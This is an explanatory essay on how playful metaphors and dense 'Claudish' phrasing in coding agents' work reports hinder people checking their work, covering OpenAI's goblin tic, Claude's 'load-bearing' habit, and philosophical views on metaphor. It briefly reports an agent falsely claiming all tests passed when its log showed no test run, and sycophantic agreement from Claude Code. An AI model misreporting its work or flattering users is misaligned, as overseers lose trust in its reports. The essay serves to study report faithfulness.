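# Playful metaphor in coding and analysis agents, and what it costs the people who check their work

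## What coding agents report and what a playful metaphor is

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests, and reports back, with little step-by-step direction from the person who set the task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Cline. An analysis agent analyzes data and describes the findings in prose. Both usually end a job with a written report. In 2025 and 2026, several widely used models began to write these reports in lively, figurative English. Bugs were called "goblins", and users nicknamed the dense style of Anthropic's Claude models "Claudish". An overseer is anyone who must judge the work, whether a user, a code reviewer, an auditor or another model. Overseers often have little besides the report to rely on, so it matters whether the figures of speech make it harder to tell what the agent did, how sure it is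 and what it left undone.

### From request to work report

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a small task that starts when a user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a code file. The model can act on the file only through tool calls, which are requests to run a command or to open or change a file. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out each request and returns the result. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads auth.ts and its test file. In the third turn, it edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The model then sends a final message with no tool call: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

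The harness keeps looping while the model calls tools and stops at the first response that contains only text, so a run that finishes normally always ends in prose. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to such workflows, Claude stops when it judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context, and the user gets back "something it believes works". A larger job may chain dozens of tool calls and still end the same way. A user who capped the auth.ts run at three turns would get the repaired file but no message.

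An overseer can read the log, the diff and the work report afterwards. The log is a record of the commands and edits that the agent executed, kept by the harness rather than written by the agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the user's machine. By default, it deletes session files after 30 days, according to Anthropic's settings reference. The diff is the line-by-line list of what changed in the code. Teams that review changes before accepting them usually see the diff in a pull request, which is a proposed code change submitted with a description. The work report is the agent's own account of what it did and found, usually its last message or the description of the pull request.

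An overseer can learn different things from the diff, the log and the report. A diff shows the new line of code but not whether anyone ran it. A log shows the test command and its output, but seldom the reason for a change or a doubt about it. For those, the overseer needs the report, the only one of the three that the agent writes as an account of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) uses this difference to study several thousand real coding sessions, checking the agents' narration against a log that the agents did not write.

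### Why the report is often the only thing anyone reads

People rely on agents' reports largely because the sessions are long. The sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined had a median of 59 actions, and the reports had a median of four claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a checkable statement within a report. Developers now hand off a task and use the agent's report to decide what to accept and what to look into. Agents that resume the work in a fresh session also depend on records of what came before. The design of the tools encourages this reliance. When Claude Code delegates part of a job to a subagent, a helper with its own separate session, the main agent oversees the helper but receives only its final response. Anthropic explains that the full transcript would fill up the main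 agent's working memory.

Some developers also rely on an agent's summary or test results when they check its work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use agents in their jobs. "The only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?" one of them said. Another looks over the agent's closing summary and checks that the work fits the reasons the agent gave for it. Several rely on passing tests instead of reading the code because test results are quicker to review. But one reads and approves every line because colleagues make decisions that depend on that developer knowing exactly how the code works. Participants were generally stricter with code that had to fit into an existing system than with prototypes. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company and most delegated fairly small tasks,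 so the interviews show that the habit exists but not how common it is.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed only four software engineers, each using Cline to produce a script that copies data between Excel workbooks. Three of the four read the agent's plan carefully. Once the agent started working, two looked away from the screen, and a third said, "I'm not reading all of that." Afterwards, none of them could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what its first function did. They had stopped checking once they saw that the spreadsheet was correct.

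In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) ran 45 coding sessions in which a second language model played the owner of a software project. The owner asked the agent to search the code for bugs and fix those it was confident about, then asked follow-up questions about the findings. The simulated owner saw only the conversation, not the tool calls or the diff that the harness saved at the end of each session.

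### Five kinds of figurative language

Programmers have always used metaphors, and an overseer who objected to all of them would have to reject standard terms such as "bug". "Bug" is a conventional technical metaphor, a figure of speech that has become a defined term. So are "thread", a sequence of instructions that a computer can run alongside others, and "fork", which means a copied project to people who share code and a copied process to people who write operating systems. Readers can tell from context which meaning of "fork" applies, without thinking of the utensil.

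A playful metaphor has no agreed definition. The writer chooses it to sound lively, as when an agent reports fixing "a gremlin in the cache" (a cache is a store of recently used results). The gremlin could be an out-of-date entry, an entry filed under the wrong key, or two programs writing to the cache at once. Each problem needs a different repair, and the reader can't tell from the word "gremlin" which one the agent made.

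Personification describes a file, test or program as if it acted, spoke or wanted something. An example is "the suite vouches for it", where the suite is the project's collection of tests. Real examples are often less vague than this one. Clark and colleagues quote a reply from Claude Sonnet 5 about a check that "covered str but forgot its sibling scalar-like type bytes". The check handled ordinary text but not raw bytes, which anyone can see in the code. They also quote a docstring (the description a programmer writes at the head of a function) that "promises" to skip certain files, and a reader can open the docstring to see what it contains. Some of these verbs are also partly technical terms. Most programmers understand that a function that "swallows" an error catches it and carries on without reporting it.

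Some terms come from other trades. In building, a "load-bearing" wall holds up what is above it. The term can be nearly as exact in code if it means that some other named part fails when this one is removed, but it has been used more loosely. Jadhav (2026), in *Claudialect*, an essay on the verbal habits of Claude Code, collects cases of the model applying the word to functions, paragraphs and, in one secondhand report, fictional characters, and argues that a metaphor used for everything no longer distinguishes anything.

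The last kind comes from the program rather than the model. While Claude Code works, the terminal shows a single verb such as "Flibbertigibbeting" or "Moonwalking", and afterwards it may print a line like "Sautéed for 12s". Anthropic does not officially publish the default list, according to *I felt soothed by Claude Code's Spinner Verbs*, a post on Classmethod's developer blog. The list became public in March 2026 when the company accidentally released the program's code, a leak reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). Jadhav describes a fixed list of about 185 verbs, from which the program picks one at random, and a second list of eight past-tense verbs. Users can add their own verbs or replace the defaults through the spinnerVerbs setting, which Anthropic documents.

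So the status verbs, even the sensible ones, carry no information about the task. In "Sautéed for 12s", only the duration is informative. *About the Verbs*, a page on the fan gallery The Verbs of Claude, lists "Calculating" and "Analyzing" alongside "Razzle-dazzling". A user who sees "Calculating" learns no more about what the agent is doing than one who sees "Razzle-dazzling", and is rather more likely to be misled.

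The model sometimes writes text that the interface normally adds. Claude Code can add a line to each saved change crediting Claude as co-author, and users can turn this off with a setting. Jadhav cites several complaints that the model then wrote the line itself.

### A test for telling them apart

The five kinds sort phrases by where they come from. A more useful test for an overseer is whether a reader can derive from the phrase a statement that the log or the diff could confirm or refute. "Forgot its sibling type bytes" passes, since the reader can look in the diff for a check that now includes bytes. "A gremlin in the cache" fails. "The suite vouches for it" barely passes at best, because one reader will think the agent ran every test and all of them passed, while another will think only that the project has tests covering the change. Only the first reading is a statement about what the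 agent did.

Plain language can fail too. "Improved robustness" contains no gremlins and gives the reader nothing to look up.

A phrase can pass the test and still be false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared claims from real reports with the matching logs. One agent had written "All tests pass", which is literal and checkable, but its log held only file reads and text searches through the test files, with no command that ran a test. Another agent reported posting a review comment on a pull request, and its log contained the one command that posted it. A claim that the agent left something alone can also pass the test, since the log supports "I did not modify the config" if no entry touches that file.

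Statements about outcomes are harder to sort. A log can show that the tests passed, but not that "the bug is fixed". An agent's doubts about its own work may also not appear in either record. The test therefore works better on statements about what the agent did than on statements about how sure it is.

### One repair, reported five ways

Take an invented case. A billing program asks a server for an invoice, and when the server takes too long to answer, the program asks again. Code that does this is a retry loop, and this one has no limit, so when the server is down the program asks forever. An agent repairs it and runs some tests. A literal report might read:

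> In `billing/client.py`, `fetch_invoice` retried a timed-out request without limit. It now makes at most five attempts, waits 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds between them, and then raises `InvoiceTimeout`. I ran `tests/test_client.py` and all 14 tests passed, including a new one with a simulated server that never responds. I did not test it against the live server, and I did not check whether `nightly_sync.py` handles the new error.

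In conventional terms it gets shorter:

> I capped the retry loop in `fetch_invoice` (`billing/client.py`) at five attempts, with exponential backoff starting at 1 s. If all five fail, it throws `InvoiceTimeout`. All 14 tests in `tests/test_client.py` pass, including a new one against a mock server that hangs. I haven't tested the change live or checked whether `nightly_sync.py` handles the new exception.

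"Backoff", "throws", "green", "mock" and "hangs" are all figures of speech, and a working programmer reads straight through them. A newcomer would have to learn that exponential backoff means waiting longer after each failure, usually twice as long, but can look that up. There is nowhere to look up the next one:

> Evicted the retry gremlin! It was gnawing on the same dead request all night. Now it gives up with dignity, and the suite vouches for it.

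A reader can tell that the program used to keep retrying and now stops at some point. The report omits the number of attempts, the file, and the error it stops with. It also gives no hint that anything remains unchecked, though the owner of the billing program would probably most want to know that `nightly_sync.py` hasn't been checked.

It would be easy to blame the gremlin for all this. But the same agent could have written:

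> I evicted a gremlin from `fetch_invoice` in `billing/client.py` that gnawed on timed-out requests forever. It now gets five bites, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds to digest between them, and then raises `InvoiceTimeout`. All 14 tests in `tests/test_client.py` pass, including a new one with a simulated server that never answers. I'm still in the dark about the live server, which I haven't tried, and about whether `nightly_sync.py` handles the new error, which I haven't checked.

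Or, with no playfulness whatever:

> Improved the reliability of the retry logic and verified that it works as expected.

| Version | What changed | Where | What the agent tested | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Five attempts, stated waits, then a named error | File and function | 14 named-file tests, one of them new | Live server; `nightly_sync.py` |
| Conventional | The same, if backoff means doubling | File and function | The same | The same |
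| Playful, short | Retrying now stops at some point | No answer | Perhaps some tests | No answer |
| Playful, complete | The same as the literal version | File and function | The same | The same |
| Plain, empty | Something about retries | No answer | No answer | No answer |

The short playful report and the plain, empty one leave out nearly all the same facts the overseer needs, and tone is not the reason. Comparing the literal report with the short playful one would therefore mostly measure the effect of the missing facts. To isolate the effect of the metaphor, one has to compare the literal report with the complete playful one, which keeps every fact. Even with all the facts, the reader of the playful report has to work out that a "bite" is an attempt, and that "it" in the second sentence must mean the function, because the agent has just evicted the gremlin.

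## How playful metaphors spread through coding agents

Real reports contain plenty of metaphors like the gremlin in the invented billing report. From late 2025, OpenAI's models wrote about goblins and gremlins more and more often, and in the spring of 2026 users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models described everything as "load-bearing". OpenAI traced its models' habit to a reward it had used in training, and published figures. An Anthropic engineer has given the fullest explanation for Claude's habits, but without figures.

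### Goblins in ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These were relative increases in rare words, and OpenAI did not find them especially alarming at the time.

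Mentions of "goblin" rose more with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing them. ChatGPT users could choose a personality for the model, and each choice added a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. In the prompt for the "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI asked for a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

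Those two percentages give a rate. Imagine 100,000 responses with 1,000 goblins among them. The 2,500 Nerdy responses would contain 667 goblins, or about 0.27 each. The other 97,500 would share the remaining 333, or about 0.0034 each. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 78, and the answer is the same whatever totals one starts from:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

Responses from the Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as responses elsewhere in ChatGPT. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model wasn't following an internet trend, which should have shown up more evenly across ChatGPT. But the ratio alone doesn't show that anything went wrong in training. A prompt that asks for playful language will produce some, and people who choose a nerdy personality may already talk more about fantasy games.

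The stronger evidence came from the training itself. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to the same task, a reward signal scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used Codex to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited.

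Both sets of answers came from the same tasks, so a dataset full of questions about folklore could not have produced the difference. But the 76.2% is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how much mentioning a goblin raised the score. OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness and had not meant to favor goblins, but a creature metaphor was apparently a dependable way to score well on playfulness.

### How the habit reached other prompts

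OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins also appeared without that prompt. To find out why, the company tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

The same proportional increase can add very different numbers of goblins. Suppose that Nerdy answers initially contain 78 mentions of goblins per 10,000 responses and other answers contain one. If both rates double, the Nerdy answers gain 78 mentions per 10,000 responses and the others gain one. A user without the Nerdy prompt would hardly notice the change, at least at first.

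A model uses the same weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, for every prompt. The Nerdy prompt is extra text at the start of the input. If training changes the weights so that "goblin" becomes more likely after that text, the same change may make it more likely after other text too, unless another part of training counteracts this. More generally, OpenAI says that reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a habit learned under one prompt will appear only under that prompt.

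A second stage of training can then strengthen the habit. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, and some of the examples are answers that a model wrote earlier. Suppose a model explains a caching fault in two ways, and the version with a gremlin gets a slightly higher score for playfulness. The cycle that OpenAI describes would then run as follows:

1. Training makes answers like the higher-scoring one more likely, including their gremlins.
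2. The model writes a large number of new answers, and more of them contain gremlins than before.
3. The company uses some of these answers as examples for fine-tuning, perhaps because the code in them is correct.
4. The model learns to imitate the examples word for word and becomes more likely to write "gremlin" in general.
5. Its next batch of answers contains still more gremlins, and some of those can become examples in turn.

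By the fourth step, a model no longer needs a reward to learn the word. It can learn it from an example, even when the Nerdy prompt is absent.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. OpenAI never released that model with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. A more direct test would be to train the same model with and without the suspect reward and compare the results. OpenAI reports no such test and writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. Even so, few verbal habits of language models have a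 history this well documented, because outsiders can't search a company's rewards and training data.

### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which reduced mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward that favored them and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These last two changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tried the new model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately.

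For GPT-5.5, OpenAI therefore added a rule to the instructions that Codex gives the model. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quotes the rule from the copy of the instructions that OpenAI posted on GitHub. The rule, which appears twice, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons "or other animals or creatures" unless the creature is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

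Gizmodo also reports that Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched chat logs from agents running on GPT-5.5. At least one agent had used "goblin" in several messages in a single day, and to the reporter it looked like a substitute for a word such as "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied to Roth that this was "indeed one of the reasons", and denied elsewhere that the affair was a marketing gimmick. If the reporter read the logs correctly, this use of "goblin" is a nuisance for anyone checking the agent's work, because it can be mistaken for a diagnosis, while "thingy" would at least suggest that the agent hasn't identified what it is describing.

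The rule doesn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a short command that starts Codex without the line about goblins, for users who want the creatures back. The rule also covers only animals and creatures. An agent could obey it and still report that the cache "had a hangover", and the overseer would learn no more about the repair from that than from the gremlin.

### Claudish and the count of "load-bearing"

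Claudish, the style of Anthropic's models, is less conspicuous than references to goblins. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as compact technical vocabulary packed into very short statements about complicated relationships. Deng's examples include "load-bearing" and "gated on", which means that something happens only if a condition holds. Deng found that many of the words already existed in various technical fields, but the models were new in drawing on all those fields at once, which an individual might not be able to do.

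Much of Claudish is therefore not playful. "Byte-identical", a phrase that Deng now uses in conversation too, means that two files match in every byte, which anyone can check by comparing them. Some people use the name "Claudish" more loosely, so two people who say they dislike it may have different habits in mind. The blogger cmart (2026), in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, complains mainly of short, punchy sentences and showy phrases, which is nearly the opposite of Deng's complaint.

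The best-known count of these metaphors is for "load-bearing." Jadhav reports that one user counted 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 and 12.0 in Opus 4.7, a 24-fold increase. Someone filed a complaint about the word on Claude Code's public issue tracker (issue 53454) on April 26, 2026. That was ten days after Opus 4.7 was released, going by the date of Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

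The factor of 24 is unreliable. A rate of 0.5 could come from a single use in 20,000 words, and one more use in the same text would have halved the factor to 12. The user's projects may also have changed between the two counts. According to Axios, Anthropic changed the default level of reasoning in Claude Code when it released Opus 4.7, so a difference between counts made there could reflect the new setting as well as the new model. Jadhav considers one person's count weak evidence for the figure, but thinks the complaints are consistent enough to leave no doubt that use of the word jumped. A discussion on the forum Hacker News of how to stop the word drew 229 comments, and users went on reporting it in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

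Louis Abraham did a much larger count, sorting pull request descriptions from GitHub into eight groups by their wording, without choosing in advance which words to look for. One group grew from 1.0% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026. Gruber (2026), who quotes these figures on the blog Daring Fireball, takes them as a measure of how repetitive Claude's word choice is.

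Abraham's method identifies a vocabulary, though, which doesn't prove who wrote the text. Text from another model with the same habits would land in the same group, and so might text from a programmer who has picked up the words from an agent, as Deng has. The method also puts every description into one of the eight groups, however poorly it fits. The 45% is not the share of descriptions that contain "load-bearing", let alone the share that contain a playful metaphor. The count does show that a style that was rare in pull requests became common within about eighteen months.

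Gruber worries that watermarking will make the repetition worse. Such a watermark slightly shifts a model's word choices so that software can later recognize the text. Google's white paper on one scheme, SynthID-Text, reports some loss of variety between responses. But in late August 2026, Gruber still described Claude's watermark as a future feature, so it can hardly have caused the rise Abraham had measured by mid-year.

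Claude's style may also have spread to other companies' models. The blogger cmart hears it in Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and attributes this to distillation, or training one model on another's output. That would resemble the fine-tuning loop at OpenAI, except that the examples would pass from one company to another. cmart offers no count to support this impression.

### Files that argue and tests that vouch

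Personification is the part of Claudish most like the goblins. One user collected lines from conversations with Claude Fable 5, another of Anthropic's models, and translated them into literal English. The translations below have essentially the same meaning as that user's.

| What the model wrote | What it meant |
|---|---|
| "The prompt will lag the disk, the disk will not lie to you." | Rely on the saved files, because the prompt may be out of date. |
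| "The files argue back, the talk doesn't." | A written file can contradict what people are saying in a discussion. |
| "A green suite vouches for the paths it took" | Passing tests are evidence about the parts of the program that they ran. |
| "Tasks wearing a question's clothes" | Requests for work that the user phrased as questions. |
| "The trust check now says it bluntly." | The check now reports the problem directly. |
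| "Build instruments that would rather die than guess" | Build tools that stop at an error instead of carrying on with an assumption. |

Most of these lines present a relationship between two things as an action by one of them. A file that contradicts a statement "argues", and a test that supplies evidence "vouches". Some of the lines are more informative than they look. "Vouches for the paths it took" limits the evidence to the code that the tests ran, unlike "the suite vouches for it" in the billing report. "Says it bluntly" is much less useful, because a reader who has lost track of what "it" refers to cannot recover the problem from the sentence.

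The collector suggests that such verbs let the model state relationships compactly, and points out that the literal versions are often longer. That explains the files that argue back, but brevity doesn't explain two other figures of speech. "Tasks wearing a question's clothes" is five words long, while "tasks phrased as questions" is four. The line about instruments that would rather die is also longer than "build tools that fail fast", which uses a standard programming term.

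A handful of lines that someone saved because they were odd can't show how common playful metaphor is. Clark and colleagues found that leading models use inanimate subjects more often than paraphrases of the same text do. But inanimate subjects are a broader category, which includes sentences that aren't playful, such as "The function returns a number."

### Writing for other models

In September 2026, Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude, explained why Opus 4.6 had been the company's last model to write really well. According to *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Kernion said that Anthropic had concentrated more on mathematics and code in the later models and had also given them a great deal of training in writing technical explanations for other AI models. Kernion regards this training as the main source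 of Claudish.

Kernion compared the models to people who talk only within their own group and develop a way of speaking that outsiders can't follow. A language model can keep far more text in working memory than a person can, and it picks up finer details, so prose that suits a model seems too dense to a human reader. Kernion traced the problem to the rewards used in training, some of which favor text that models understand well while others favor text that people find easy. The more a company trains on mathematics and code, the more it has to reward concise, readable explanations to compensate.

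IT之家 does not explain how Anthropic set up these rewards. In a simple version, one model would write an explanation, a second model would use it to solve a problem, and the first would earn a reward if the second succeeded. A clear explanation would score well, but so would a dense one that the second model could decipher, even if a tired programmer could not.

The billing repair shows what might come out. Here is an invented report on it in dense Claudish:

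> `fetch_invoice` now attempt-gated at five, then raises; `nightly_sync.py` inherits the raise, handling unproven. Suite green, live path untouched.

This contains far more information than the report about the evicted gremlin. It gives the function, the limit, the program that will receive the new error, and the fact that nobody has shown that the program can handle it. A reader who remembers the whole session could probably work out the rest. An overseer who has only these two sentences may not know what "untouched" means. It could be a warning that the agent did not test against the live server, or it could mean only that the agent did not change the code that connects to the server.

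OpenAI's goblin metaphors came from a reward for being playful with people, while Claudish, if Kernion is right, came from rewards for being understood by machines. These origins would cause different problems in a work report. A model that has learned to be playful may write "gremlin" instead of naming the fault. A model that has learned to write for other models may include the fault, its cause and the remaining doubt, but compress them so much that a person can't tell them apart.

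Kernion's explanation accounts for the density better than it does for the personification. Rewards for writing that other models understand would plausibly produce "attempt-gated". It is harder to see why they would produce descriptions of instruments that would rather die than guess, since another model would understand "fail fast". Perhaps a separate reward favored lively phrasing, as at OpenAI, but no one has published evidence of one at Anthropic.

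OpenAI's account also has stronger evidence than Kernion's. OpenAI compared scores, tracked mentions through training and searched its data. Kernion presumably knows how Anthropic trained Claude, but the explanation as reported is an informed opinion, not backed by a comparison of models trained with and without the rewards in question.

Another possible cause is training that penalizes long answers, which may teach a model to compress its sentences. Clark and colleagues examined this possibility in an experiment. Some users think that Claude Code's built-in instructions contain the word "load-bearing" and so encourage its use, though they base this partly on the model's own description of those instructions. cmart raises the possibility that the voice emerged from millions of small choices by human raters, but doubts it because centuries of writers competing for readers never produced anything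 like it.

Human raters do seem to have caused an earlier habit, that of telling users they are right. In July 2025, Claude Code asked a user about deleting some code, the user typed "Yes please", and it replied "You're absolutely right!" Jadhav connects the phrase with research Anthropic published in 2023, which found that people choosing the better of two answers tended to prefer the one that agreed with them. A model trained on such choices learns to agree first. Anthropic later released Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained to flatter less, and by the new year people were complaining about other words.

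What a company can do about a habit depends on its cause. OpenAI could search its data for "goblin", and it could drop the reward behind the habit because it had already retired the personality that the reward served. Anthropic has no similar word to search for, since every term in an overdense sentence may be acceptable on its own. It is also unlikely to give up training on mathematics and code, which is much of what its customers pay for. Kernion proposes adding a counterweight. Kernion thinks Anthropic found a better balance in Opus 5.5, which it had announced the day before in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), but does not claim that the new model writes better than Opus 4.6.

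## Three views of what playful metaphor costs

OpenAI treated its models' references to goblins as a fault and tried to remove them, and Anthropic has been trying to make Claude easier to read. Users disagree about whether such habits do real harm. Critics think playful metaphor makes an agent harder to oversee. Defenders think it is harmless, and sometimes better than the literal alternative. Skeptics think the dispute over wording distracts from an overseer's real problem, which is false or incomplete reports.

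Much of the best reasoning on all sides comes from philosophers, psychologists and a computer scientist, most of whom wrote decades before coding agents existed. They were writing about other subjects, and not all of their arguments apply to work reports.

### The case that it weakens oversight

The critics' argument has three premises. Overseers act on what they read in the report, a report can guide them only if it contains claims they could check, and a playful metaphor leaves unclear what the agent changed, what it did, or how far the change goes. If all three are true, an overseer loses some guidance whenever a metaphor replaces a claim.

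An obvious objection to the first premise is that overseers can check other sources, but those sources aren't always used or available. A developer puzzled by "gremlin" can open the diff, though developers often decide from the report whether to do so, and few will look for a problem that the agent says it has fixed. The developer can also ask the agent what it meant, but only while the session exists. An auditor who reads a pull request a year later may have only the description, because the session files are usually gone by then. The premise is weakest for the developer who reads and approves every line, for whom a silly summary is merely annoying.

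Critics can support the second premise with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of what people in a conversation expect of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* sorts these expectations, which Grice called maxims, into four categories. Quantity means giving as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Quality means trying to say what is true, Relation means being relevant, and Manner means being clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity. "Evicted the retry gremlin!", from the invented billing report, is relevant and more or less true, but it is obscure and gives the billing program's owner far too little information.

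In one of Grice's examples, a driver says, "I'm low on gas", and someone answers that there is a station around the corner. The driver will assume that the speaker thinks the station may be open, because otherwise the answer would have little point. An overseer who reads "the suite vouches for it" similarly assumes that the agent ran the suite. If it didn't, the overseer has a false belief, even though the agent never wrote that it had run a test.

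Defenders can also draw on Grice, who regarded a metaphor as an open breach of the maxim of truthfulness that the listener is supposed to notice. Readers know that an agent's "gremlin" isn't literal, so they look for another meaning. That works when only one other meaning fits. But "a gremlin in the cache" could describe at least three faults, so a reader can recognize the metaphor without learning which fault the agent repaired.

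The maxims can also conflict. A speaker may have to choose between giving less information than the listener wants and making a claim without enough evidence. An agent that has stopped a fault without finding its cause faces this choice. Both "gremlin" and "I have not found the cause" avoid a made-up diagnosis, but the second also tells the reader that the cause is unknown.

The most radical support for the third premise, that a playful metaphor leaves the important things open, comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson's *What Metaphors Mean* (1978). Davidson argued that a metaphor means what its words literally mean and nothing more. Most metaphors are therefore false, but they prompt people to notice likenesses, and there is "no limit to what a metaphor calls to our attention". One of his arguments is that if "He was burned up" had once carried a hidden second meaning, that meaning should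 have survived when the metaphor died and became an ordinary idiom. But the idiom now means only that he was very angry, while the living metaphor would have made people picture smoke coming out of his ears.

On this account, an agent that writes "I evicted the gremlin" asserts only that it removed a small imaginary creature. The overseer has to fill in everything about retries and time limits.

Davidson compares metaphor with lying and notes that the same sentence, with the same meaning, can be used for either. Someone who lies by saying "Lattimore's a Communist" can try to escape blame by later claiming to have spoken metaphorically. If an agent writes "All 14 tests pass" and the log contains no test run, the report is clearly false. But if it writes "the suite vouches for it", an overseer who objects must first settle what "vouches for" means.

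Critics should be careful about relying on Davidson, though, because he considered metaphor legitimate in science, philosophy and law, and explicitly disagreed with those who call it confusing. He also thought that one could go on forever spelling out what any use of language, literal or not, makes people notice. And people do seem to treat metaphors as claims. If a colleague calls the new manager a bulldozer, others will cite meetings that support or contradict the description.

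The critics don't need Davidson's whole theory. Max Black, a philosopher whose account Davidson attacked, thought that metaphors have a content of their own. But Black didn't think a metaphor had to convey a definite point of similarity to succeed, as the philosopher Richard Boyd explains in his 1979 essay *Metaphor and theory change*. Black and Davidson disagreed more about how metaphors work than about what they do to readers, and both accounts allow two competent readers to take different things from the same metaphor.

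Context narrows down what a metaphor could mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when Romeo likens Juliet to the sun, listeners have to work out that her balcony is the east and that Rosaline, his previous love, is the moon. They can do this because they hear the rest of the speech. Someone reviewing a pull request titled "Evict retry gremlin" may have no such context.

Defenders have a better answer to this premise. A writer can supply the missing facts alongside the metaphor, as in the complete playful version of the billing report. Critics have to concede this, because their premise holds only for metaphors that replace a claim. Their argument is therefore much narrower than "agents should not be playful".

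### Dijkstra's fines, and what programmers complain of now

Another worry is that personification leads readers to take away more than the writer meant. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this case in a 1985 talk, *On anthropomorphism in science*. He and a hundred other scientists had once watched a film of an amoeba dividing. When the two halves separated, the whole audience sighed with relief, as though two creatures had struggled free of each other. Dijkstra argued that any likeness between a person and a thing is negligible compared with the differences, and that people who describe a thing as a person lose control over which human connotations the description carries.

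An agent might write, for example, that a test suite "vouches" for its code. A person who vouches for a colleague has usually judged the colleague as a whole and has a reputation to lose, whereas a test suite compares some outputs with the ones its author expected. A reader who takes "vouches" even slightly in its human sense will trust the code in situations that no test covers.

Dijkstra's *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988) argues that programmers should call a bug an error, because the image of a bug sneaking in while nobody is looking disguises the fact that the programmer made it. The new word would also change how people judged a program, since one that seemed almost correct when it had a single bug would be called wrong when it had an error. To stop people from describing parts of programs as persons, Dijkstra suggested that departments consider fines, from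 a quarter for undergraduates to five dollars for faculty.

The point about blame applies fairly well to coding agents. An agent can write a retry loop with no limit and later report that it "evicted a gremlin" from the loop. An overseer who reads only that report will not learn that the agent made the mistake, which would help them decide how closely to check its other work.

Programmers have ignored Dijkstra on "bug" for nearly forty years, and it is hard to point to any harm this has done. When they say a program "wants" a file name, they mean that it behaves as if it wanted one, and other programmers understand this. Dijkstra's main complaint was that picturing components as people leads programmers to reason about a program by imagining it run, when they should be proving things about its text. That complaint has little bearing on a work report, which mostly describes what happened when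 something ran, but Dijkstra's objection to stray connotations still applies.

Working programmers' complaints about agents support the first two premises better than the third. In *Write for people* (2026), the engineer Vicki Boykis writes that she can no longer make sense of many pull request titles and descriptions now that machines write so many of them.

Boykis accepts jargon as shorthand between peers in the same field, but objects to long machine-written explanations that reach everyone else. But the essay's example of bad writing begins "Performed a scheduled dependency refresh as part of ongoing maintenance practices", which has no playful metaphor. Boykis prefers "Bumped dependencies" (updated the outside packages the project uses), and "bumped" is a figure of speech.

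Another programmer changed Claude Code's default instructions after it proposed a fix so that "a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". "Hung" and "wedge" are old programming slang for getting stuck. The sentence is hard mainly because readers need to know already what a study and a deep link are in that system and how one could block the other. Both programmers are complaining about prose written without the reader in mind. Playful metaphor is one example of this, but apparently not the one that bothers them most.

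### The case that it is harmless or useful

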